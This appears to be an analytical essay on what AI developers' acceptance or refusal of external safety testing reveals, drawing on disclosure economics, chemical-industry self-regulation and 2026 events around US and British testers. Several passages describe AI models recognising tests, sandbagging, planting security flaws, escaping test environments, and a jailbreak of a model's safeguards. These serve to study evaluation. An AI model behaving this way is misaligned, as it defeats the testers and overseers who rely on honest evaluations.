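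Smith thinks that this explanation fits industries such as pharmaceuticals, where investors can't predict when trial results will arrive. Where managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosure is more likely to explain their silence. Leading AI developers test their own models for cyber and biological dangers before release, so they could hardly claim ignorance of these. That claim is more believable from a small company, or about a danger that nobody measures well yet, such as a model's tendency to deceive its supervisors.

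Unravelling also depends on observers being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although under the theory they would have revealed nearly everything. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their stated expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

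A minority of trusting observers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose that the test is free, a quarter of observers always value silence at 50, and the rest reason correctly. Developers below 20 then stay silent, because the sceptical observers value them at 10 and the trusting ones at 50, a weighted average of 20.

AI testing provides little of the feedback that made receivers in the experiment warier. There are few major releases, serious accidents are rare, and most customers never learn whether outsiders tested the product they use. Government testers and specialist journalists see many cases and may judge silence more accurately. If developers are like the senders in the experiment, their decision to refuse testing depends on both what they think of the model and how they expect their audience to interpret a refusal.

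### Where AI tests differ from counting apples

Grossman's seller knows what is in the box before the customer opens it, but an AI developer may not know what outside testers will find, because they bring methods and expertise that its staff lack. The developer must then decide whether to accept testing based on its estimate of the chances of passing.

Accepting a test can still show confidence of passing. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), two people who start with different beliefs each expect, roughly speaking, that a more informative test will bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose the public puts the chance that a model is safe at 60% and the developer puts it at 95%. Safe models pass the test 90% of the time and dangerous ones 30%. The public's confidence that the model is safe will rise to 82%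 after a pass and fall to 18% after a failure. The developer thinks a pass is 87% likely, so it expects the test to raise the public's confidence to 73% on average. A developer that thought its model only 30% likely to be safe would expect the same test to lower the public's confidence to 48% on average. If both developers care only about public trust, the first will therefore accept the test and the second will refuse it.

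However, a developer can also be confident of passing because it thinks the test is weak. Testers with little time or access may miss a dangerous capability. If a test catches 60% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a developer that knows its model is dangerous still has a 40% chance of passing. An observer who thought the model 20% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate only to 9% after a pass.

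An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. An AI might likewise follow the rules during a test and pursue other aims afterwards. It might also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose to hide what it can do. The paper gives an early example in which Claude 3.7, told that a high biology score would block its release, planned to answer some questions wrong, then suspected that its ethics were being tested and answered correctly.

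In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it plants no security flaws in any of them. Before testing, the assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to plant flaws once in use. If a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

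But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test will behave perfectly in all 1,000, just as an aligned one would, so a clean record leaves the odds even. Most cases will lie between these extremes, and some may be close to this one. Suppose that the misaligned assistant recognises 99 tests in 100 and plants flaws in 1% of the tasks it mistakes for real work. A clean record then lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 47.5%. A developer unaware of this may be sincerely confident that the assistant will pass, even though passing would be only weak evidence that it is aligned.

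There is also no agreed pass mark. Brundage and colleagues say that standards for work between companies and outside assessors are only starting to develop. A tester may report that a model solved a certain share of hacking tasks, but without an agreed limit the developer can present a wide range of results as a pass. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it.

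It may not be clear which results are good. Milgrom calls one piece of news more favourable than another if it leads to a higher opinion of the product whatever people believed beforehand. Everyone agrees that more apples are better than fewer, but an AI's skill at finding software flaws attracts a security firm and alarms a regulator. If a developer's audiences disagree about which result would be worst, they will disagree about what to infer from its silence.

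Grossman argued that when buyers can't inspect a product, the seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe later, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes, and a company confident in its model's safety would expect this to cost little. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Harm from AI also depends on what users do with it, and the damage from a disaster could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

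### Which tests a developer picks

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. For example, if a model's scores on ten tests fall at random between 0 and 100, they will average about 50, but the best three will average about 82. A careful buyer assumes that the unreported scores are no higher than the lowest reported one. An observer of AI testing can do the same only if they know how many other tests the developer could have reported.

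Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of checking an approach the company has chosen.

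This freedom lets an observer separate confidence from concern. In the formula from the argument for concern, *p × r × L* was the harm that a test is likely to prevent. A developer that accepts tests only to show that its model passes them gives that term no weight, so it accepts only if

*q < (b − K) / h*

If the gain in trust *b* is 25, the cost *K* is 15 and the harm *h* from a damaging finding is 50, as before, the developer refuses any test it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of failing.

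Suppose two developers can each choose between a familiar test, which mostly repeats work the developer has already done, and an open-ended one, in which specialists attack the model however they like. Both developers put the chance of a damaging finding at 2% in the familiar test and 40% in the open-ended one. The familiar test would remove 1% of the risk and the open-ended one 20%. The concerned developer puts the probability of harm at 10% and the loss at 2,000, as before.

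| Test | Developer that only wants to be seen passing | Developer that is concerned about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | +9 | +11 |
| Open-ended | −10 | +30 |

A developer that is merely confident and wants to be seen passing chooses familiar tests that it expects to pass. One that is concerned about AI risk chooses open-ended tests because they prevent more harm, even though they are far more likely to produce bad results.

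The prediction is less reliable if observers reward hard tests. Suppose the open-ended test earns 45 points of trust instead of 25, and the developer thinks it has only a 10% chance of failing. Taking the test is then worth 25 to the developer, even if it doesn't care about safety. So accepting a hard test doesn't by itself show concern about safety. Observers also need to know whether the developer thought it might fail. They might judge this from the developer's earlier results, the record of similar models, or how freely the testers could set the tasks.

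Accepting an easy test is weaker evidence that a developer is unconcerned about AI risk than accepting a hard one. A worried developer may run the hard tests in-house, where a bad result won't become public, and give outsiders the routine ones. It may also find that nobody outside can run the test it wants.

Confidence alone also does not easily explain why companies publish bad news. Smith notes that managers often do so, and more often than the standard models predict. He suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they delay. AI developers may have the same motives, so a willingness to risk bad news suggests concern more than confidence, but does not prove it.

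### Refusing a test that one expects to pass

The developer with a score of 29 turned down a test that would have raised its standing by 14 points, because the test would have cost it 15. It did not refuse out of fear of the result. A company that refuses to delay a release by a month for testing may be in the same position.

A developer may also expect to pass a test and still expect to lose public trust. Safe models might pass the test 90% of the time and dangerous ones 30%. If the public is already 90% sure that the model is safe and the developer is 80% sure, the developer would put its chance of passing at 78%. A pass would raise the public's confidence only to 96%, while a failure would lower it to 56%, so the developer would expect it to fall to about 88% on average. A company with a good reputation can therefore have reason to refuse a test that it will probably pass.

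A developer can also expect a bad result and still believe that its model is safe. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. A developer that doesn't trust journalists to report a false alarm fairly may refuse testing because of its view of the tests and the press.

Finally, revealing good results can hurt a firm. Smith describes models in which disclosure also informs competitors. News that a firm has found a profitable market may attract rivals, so the firm keeps quiet. In a version Wagenhofer published in 1990, a firm may disclose only middling results, because very good ones would provoke an outsider to act against it. An AI developer that has made a large advance might likewise refuse outside testing so that rivals don't learn what is possible, even if it is sure that its model would pass.

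## The view that accepting tests protects reputation and forestalls regulation

A developer may accept outside testing to protect its reputation and forestall regulation, even if it neither fears what testers will find nor wants to prove its model safe. Customers, investors and officials can't easily judge an AI model themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how these groups rely instead on published scores, news coverage and incident reports. Agreeing to outside testing gives them something reassuring to read, and reassured officials have less reason to write binding rules. The developer gets this benefit whether its leaders think AI could kill millions of people or dismiss the risk as science fiction.

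A developer that agrees to a test to protect its reputation benefits as soon as it announces the agreement and may prefer that nobody publishes the result, while a developer confident of passing wants people to see it.

### How a weak promise can replace a law

Companies are usually said to do more than the law requires because it appeals to customers and employees. But Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, notes some evidence that consumers look at prices and don't care much about corporate responsibility. He studied the people who might otherwise demand a law. One of his examples is the vaping company JUUL, which restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. He thinks it did this to prevent stricter rules, such as a ban on all flavoured products.

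In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether self-regulation by companies reduces support for government regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants rated their support for strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after reading about companies that had agreed to regulate themselves. The companies promised containers with either 70% or 30% recycled content, and either all or half of the companies in the industry took part. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

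The researchers also ran simulations of how often the supporters of regulation would prevail.

| Voluntary programme | Cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies join, weak promise | 16% |
| All companies join, strong promise | 4% |

A weak promise from everyone lowers the figure by 52 percentage points, and strengthening the promise lowers it by only 12 more. If these percentages were the chance of a law passing, and the law would cost an industry $1 billion, the weak promise would be worth $520 million to the industry and strengthening it would be worth another $120 million. An industry that cares only about avoiding the law will strengthen its promise only if that costs less than $120 million. For AI, this suggests that all the companies will agree to external testing, but on undemanding terms.

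The experiments concerned packaging, and people may be harder to satisfy about a technology that frightens them. A voluntary programme could also backfire by drawing attention to a problem and showing that companies can afford to address it. Even if the programme doesn't prevent a law, it may delay one. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the interaction between regulators, activists and companies, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a year or two may be worth a great deal in an industry that releases new models every few months.

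### Why every company would sign

Joint promises often fail because each company would rather let its rivals bear the burden. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the economist Mancur Olson's argument that this problem shrinks in small groups, where one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to carry more than their share. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, but any one of them that stays out may prevent the rest from heading off regulation. In an earlier version of the packaging study, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Does private regulation preempt public regulation* (2017), voluntary programmes reduced the demand for laws only when nearly all companies in an industry joined.

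Suppose a law would cost each of six developers $100 million, and signing a weak promise would cost each $5 million. If all six sign, the chance of a law falls by 52 percentage points, but if even one refuses, it doesn't fall at all. A developer that sees the other five sign can therefore expect to gain $47 million by joining them, while one that thinks somebody will refuse can expect to lose $5 million by signing. A public ceremony at which all the companies sign together solves this problem because each can see that the others are committed.

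This calculation doesn't depend on what the leaders believe about AI risk, so the reputational view predicts that every major developer will sign. The other explanations can predict this too. An industry frightened by its own models might sign unanimously, and developers that fear looking bad by staying silent will nearly all accept an easy test. The reputational view's more distinctive predictions are that the terms will stay weak and that companies will do least where nobody is watching. The chemical industry has a long record against which to check those predictions.

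### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

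King and Lenox explain that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't limit how much pollution they could emit. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. No outsider had to verify the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

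King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what each plant would normally emit each year, given its size and branch of the industry. They measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate, and whether it improved.

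The members were larger and better known than other companies and depended more on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than other companies of their size and type, and after joining they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference in speed disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

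King and Lenox think that a programme without penalties can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When all of them adopt the same code, careful and careless companies look alike. Membership is also a kind of insurance, most useful to companies with poor records, because a company can cite it after an accident as proof that it wasn't negligent.

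Their data are also consistent with a more favourable view of the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier in 1990 and leave them less room to improve afterwards. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, though mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

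The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme than the evidence on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but, they argue, didn't itself affect accidents. By this method, the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. So a programme that began as a response to bad publicity may have made plants considerably safer, although the size of the effect depends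 heavily on the method.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from outside the company, which should have exposed those that had joined for show. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants, with the same result. A small effect might not have shown up in either study, but outside certification evidently didn't greatly improve members' performance.

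Companies gained from joining. According to *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018), federal safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members than to non-members, though members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Planned visits are the best measure of official goodwill because a plant's current safety performance doesn't trigger them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, also found that an accident at one company did less damage to the rest of the industry once the programme existed.

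Responsible Care therefore supports much of the reputational view. The programme's terms were weak, the companies with the most to lose joined most often, and officials treated members more gently even though their emissions fell no faster than non-members' did. Membership was not enough to show that a company was especially worried about pollution, but the evidence on accidents suggests that the programme had some use.

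### What AI companies did with earlier promises

AI companies' voluntary promises have a much shorter record. In April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the UK institute test their new models before release. The British government had presented such access as one of the summit's achievements. This seems to fit the reputational view, which predicts that companies will get credit for making a promise and then fulfil it late or not at all. But the summit statement set no deadline, so companies and officials could disagree about what the companies had promised. The institute was also new, and both sides had to work out how to share unreleased models safely.

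*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader check of the eight commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from nine more over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models to find faults, to share information about dangers with governments, and to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for each company's answers in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

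The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple came last with 13%. These companies had all signed the same promises, so an observer could not have told from the signature alone how much each could show it had done to keep them.

The answers to individual questions also varied.

| What the company documented | Companies out of 16 |
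|---|---|
| What its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| That such a forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| A programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 |

Every company belonged to a forum and described its models' abilities, which also advertises the models. Far fewer documented the harder steps. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US institute. Three more developers signed agreements in May 2026. The companies averaged only 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

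This fits the prediction that companies do most where the public can see and reward it, but the scoring exaggerates the pattern. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and the companies had promised to publish very little. A developer might guard its weights carefully and say nothing, since describing the defences could help a thief. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Some commitments also suited some signatories badly, such as weight security for companies that mostly don't develop models.

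The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the promises were closer to what the first group already did. If so, even the high scores may be weak evidence that signing changed a company's behaviour. To find out whether it did, they recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have changed because of it.

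### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

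The outside auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than finding out whether a model is dangerous. Responsible Care was limited in the same way, because its codes covered procedures and left the level of pollution to each company. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system works as intended even if its designers overlooked the most important danger. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the audit findings.

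Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. A company could in principle choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still say it had kept its word.

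Critics concentrated on this freedom. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it has an interest in the answer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. (Some evaluators also questioned the independence of outsiders who do other business with the companies they assess.)

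Among the supporters, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a "significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had made the commitment, and thought it should give people more confidence in the technology. National Law Review found the outside audits the most interesting part, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work. It also saw a case for leaving out detailed technical rules, which could soon become obsolete.

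The accord openly states a reputational aim. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that companies should develop AI safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Another passage says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It would be odd for a company to sign this if its only aim were to avoid a law. OpenAI and Amodei had gone further and asked for compulsory testing. However, a company that expects a law may hope that it will be modelled on the accord the company has already signed, with auditors the company chooses.

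The accord's timing also suggests a wish to protect reputation and forestall regulation. By then Congress and the states had reason to consider binding rules, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating the AI laboratories. A company that plans to sell shares on the stock market has a further reason to look well governed, because investors dislike scandals and unpredictable regulation. But the accord also followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Incidents like these give companies more reason to worry about both their models and their image, and either worry would lead a company to sign soon afterwards.

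The list of signatories is no more helpful. Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, signed the same text as Nvidia, which profits when the industry buys more chips. If companies with such different interests and stated views all sign, an observer can infer very little from the signatures about how worried any of the six is.

### When a reputational promise binds

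Even when a company makes a promise for the sake of its image, staff can cite the promise in internal arguments, and journalists can ask whether the company has kept it. The accord's board committees could also matter, because directors who have received a bad report from an auditor can't later say they weren't told about the problems.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, another industry body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association and had the backing of a government regulator. Twice it passed its own critical assessment of a member to the regulator, which carried out an inspection and, in one of the two cases, ordered a shutdown. Like nuclear power, the AI industry has few leading companies, but under the accord, an auditor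 who finds a serious fault has no regulator to report it to.

According to King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, effective voluntary programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have clear and impartial ways of checking compliance, often through third parties. This creates a difficulty for any programme meant to forestall a law. If the threat of a law makes companies comply, a programme that removes the threat also removes much of the reason to comply, so it is likely to work best while officials remain unconvinced by it.

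Programmes can also become stricter than their founders planned. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, conceded that Responsible Care may have begun as a defensive move to head off "an avalanche of regulation", but considered its later compulsory compliance and audits remarkable. The certification studies suggest that the audits changed little. Still, a company that joined in 1990 for the publicity would have had obligations in 2005 that it hadn't expected, and the same could happen to the accord's signatories.

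Finally, a company can both care about its image and worry about AI. In the argument for concern, accepting the burdensome test by helpful testers earned $25 million in public trust. Changing only the value of that trust gives the following results, in millions of dollars.

| Gain in public trust | Worried developer | Unworried developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15, refuses | −40.5, refuses |
| 25 | +10, accepts | −15.5, refuses |
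| 45 | +30, accepts | +4.5, accepts |

The worried developer gains 25 by accepting the test, but it would refuse if it had only one of its two motives. The test would leave it 15 worse off if it didn't care about public trust, and 30 worse off if it gave no weight to the harm that the test would prevent. Neither motive can therefore be singled out as its real reason for accepting.

With a gain of 45, both developers accept, so acceptance no longer distinguishes them. Evidence that a company expected a large reward from the public therefore makes its acceptance less informative, but it isn't evidence that the company is unconcerned about AI risk. An observer who learns that the publicity department pushed for the tests should go back to what they believed about the company before it accepted.

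## The view that access decisions reflect outside constraints

A developer's concern, confidence or care for its reputation can explain its decision about testing only if it had a choice. Sometimes a law forbids the developer to show a model to foreigners, or an official who can punish it for refusing asks it to wait. The testers may have no staff free, or the government may treat the matter as secret. On this view, many decisions to grant or refuse access are evidence about whoever set the limits and reveal little about what the developer thinks of AI risk.

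### How a constraint weakens the evidence

Let *k* be the probability that an outside constraint would have made any developer refuse. Let *a₁* be the probability that a worried developer refuses when it is free to choose, and *a₀* the same for an unworried one. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then

(*k* + (1 − *k*) × *a₁*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*) × *a₀*)

Without a constraint, the ratio is *a₁* / *a₀*. If a constraint is certain, the ratio is one, so the refusal is not evidence about belief.

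In the first invented example, 2% of worried companies and 6% of unworried ones refused an easy test, so a refusal lowered the probability that a company was worried from 50% to 25%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that something outside the company forces it to refuse, the ratio of the worried companies' refusal rate to the unworried companies' rises from 0.33 to 0.77, and a refusal lowers the probability only to 43%. Voluntary refusals are so rare here that even an unlikely constraint accounts for most refusals. The same reasoning applies to acceptance when a government can make refusal so damaging that every company accepts.

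### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order included Anthropic's foreign employees.

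Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

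AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. While the directive was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully have let a British tester use either model. For those eighteen days *k* was one, so AISI's lack of access was not evidence of what Anthropic believed.

Pressure can also lead a company to accept testing. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and to their safeguards. It also promised the government's evaluators computing power for their research and staff to work with them. The government had just kept Anthropic's best products off the market, and a company unworried about its models would probably have offered much the same to prevent a repeat, so these promises are weak evidence that Anthropic fears its own models. Its earlier work with government testers, which lasted nearly two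 years, is better evidence of concern because it began before the directive.

OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of that decision was OpenAI's own. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators called the government's handling of both companies "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked which legal powers it was using. They also asked about any changes to models that officials had requested informally, with a possible penalty if the developer declined. If officials do make such requests, a decision that looks voluntary may have been made under a threat that outsiders didn't know about.

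### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Until September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had unusually good access to Anthropic's models. It said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days later.

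Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said it was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no reason. In the same period, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release.

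An observer in early September could easily have concluded that Anthropic had stopped caring about the risk, or at least about outside scrutiny of it. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, so a worried company would have wanted it examined. OpenAI, under the same government, had given AISI access. AISI had also recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so Anthropic might have been avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had "declined to submit" the model, which suggests a free choice. That same month Amodei called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, so a critic could have accused him of hypocrisy.

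Other evidence suggested an outside constraint. According to tbreak, Anthropic's launch announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times also reported that American testing organisations had received the model. If Anthropic had been trying to avoid one awkward tester, it would have had no reason to exclude every foreign customer.

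Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays an official's explanation that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. (What the request shows about the US government's own view of AI risk is a separate matter.)

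### What is established and what is not

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Mint reported. The Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI had tested Astra. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations is also on the record.

Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed sources. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report of the Politico article,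 says Anthropic also declined to comment. Sources in two governments make the report fairly credible, but nobody has published the request itself.

Nobody has explained when the White House made the request, or whether it covered Mythos 5.1. The press inferred that Anthropic was complying because its conduct matched the request. Astra is also hard to reconcile with a policy that supposedly applied to every new frontier model. American testers may have finished with it before AISI's turn, which would have been the proper order. Or the policy may have started later than the official implied, or OpenAI may have followed it less closely than Anthropic did. If OpenAI did follow it less closely, Anthropic had more choice than the constraint view allows.

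It is even less clear whether AISI will get to test later models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test them, but the article relied on a Politico report that neither company had confirmed by 25 September. Neither AISI nor the companies have announced an end to their cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that neither AISI nor Anthropic had said whether British researchers would receive Mythos 5.1 later.

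### How the report changed the likelihoods

The formula gives a rough idea of how far the Politico report should have moved an observer. Suppose that someone thought on 31 August that there was a 20% chance that Anthropic had lost its concern about AI risk. If free to choose, an unconcerned Anthropic would shut AISI out 40% of the time and a concerned one 5% of the time. A constraint would make either of them do it. (These figures too are invented.)

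| Chance of a constraint | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Anthropic had lost concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 22% |

An observer who never considered a constraint would have moved from 20% to 67%. After the Politico report, the same observer might have put the chance of a constraint at 70%, which would bring the estimate back down almost to 20%. Most of that correction could have come earlier, because the government had shut off foreign access to the previous Mythos model in June and the launch announcement limited the new one to Americans. An observer who inferred even a 30% chance of a constraint from those facts would have raised the estimate only to 30%.

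The report does not show that Anthropic is worried about AI risk. Even if the observer were certain that the constraint existed, their estimate would only return to the original 20%.

### Secrecy and capacity

Secrecy makes constraints hard to detect. RUSI points out that a classified threshold determines which models the US government may examine first under the executive order of 2 June. So outsiders can't check whether a given model is covered. The developer may know but have reason to keep quiet, because disclosing the constraint would annoy the officials who imposed it.

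Treating a developer's silence as a bad sign assumes that a developer with a good explanation would give it. If the explanation is a confidential request from the White House, an innocent company may stay as quiet as a guilty one, so Anthropic's silence in September is weak evidence against it.

Testers' capacity can also limit access. If American testers need all 30 days that the order allows and the developer releases the model on day 31, a British tester that must wait for them gets no time before release, even though nobody has refused it access. The wait may be long because the American centre is less well equipped than Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and about eight times the centre's budget. But other American agencies can help with the testing, so the centre's budget understates what the government can do.

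### Meta, xAI and the European code

Developers also give legal reasons for refusing. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models from August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign as a simple way to show that they complied. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate those models.

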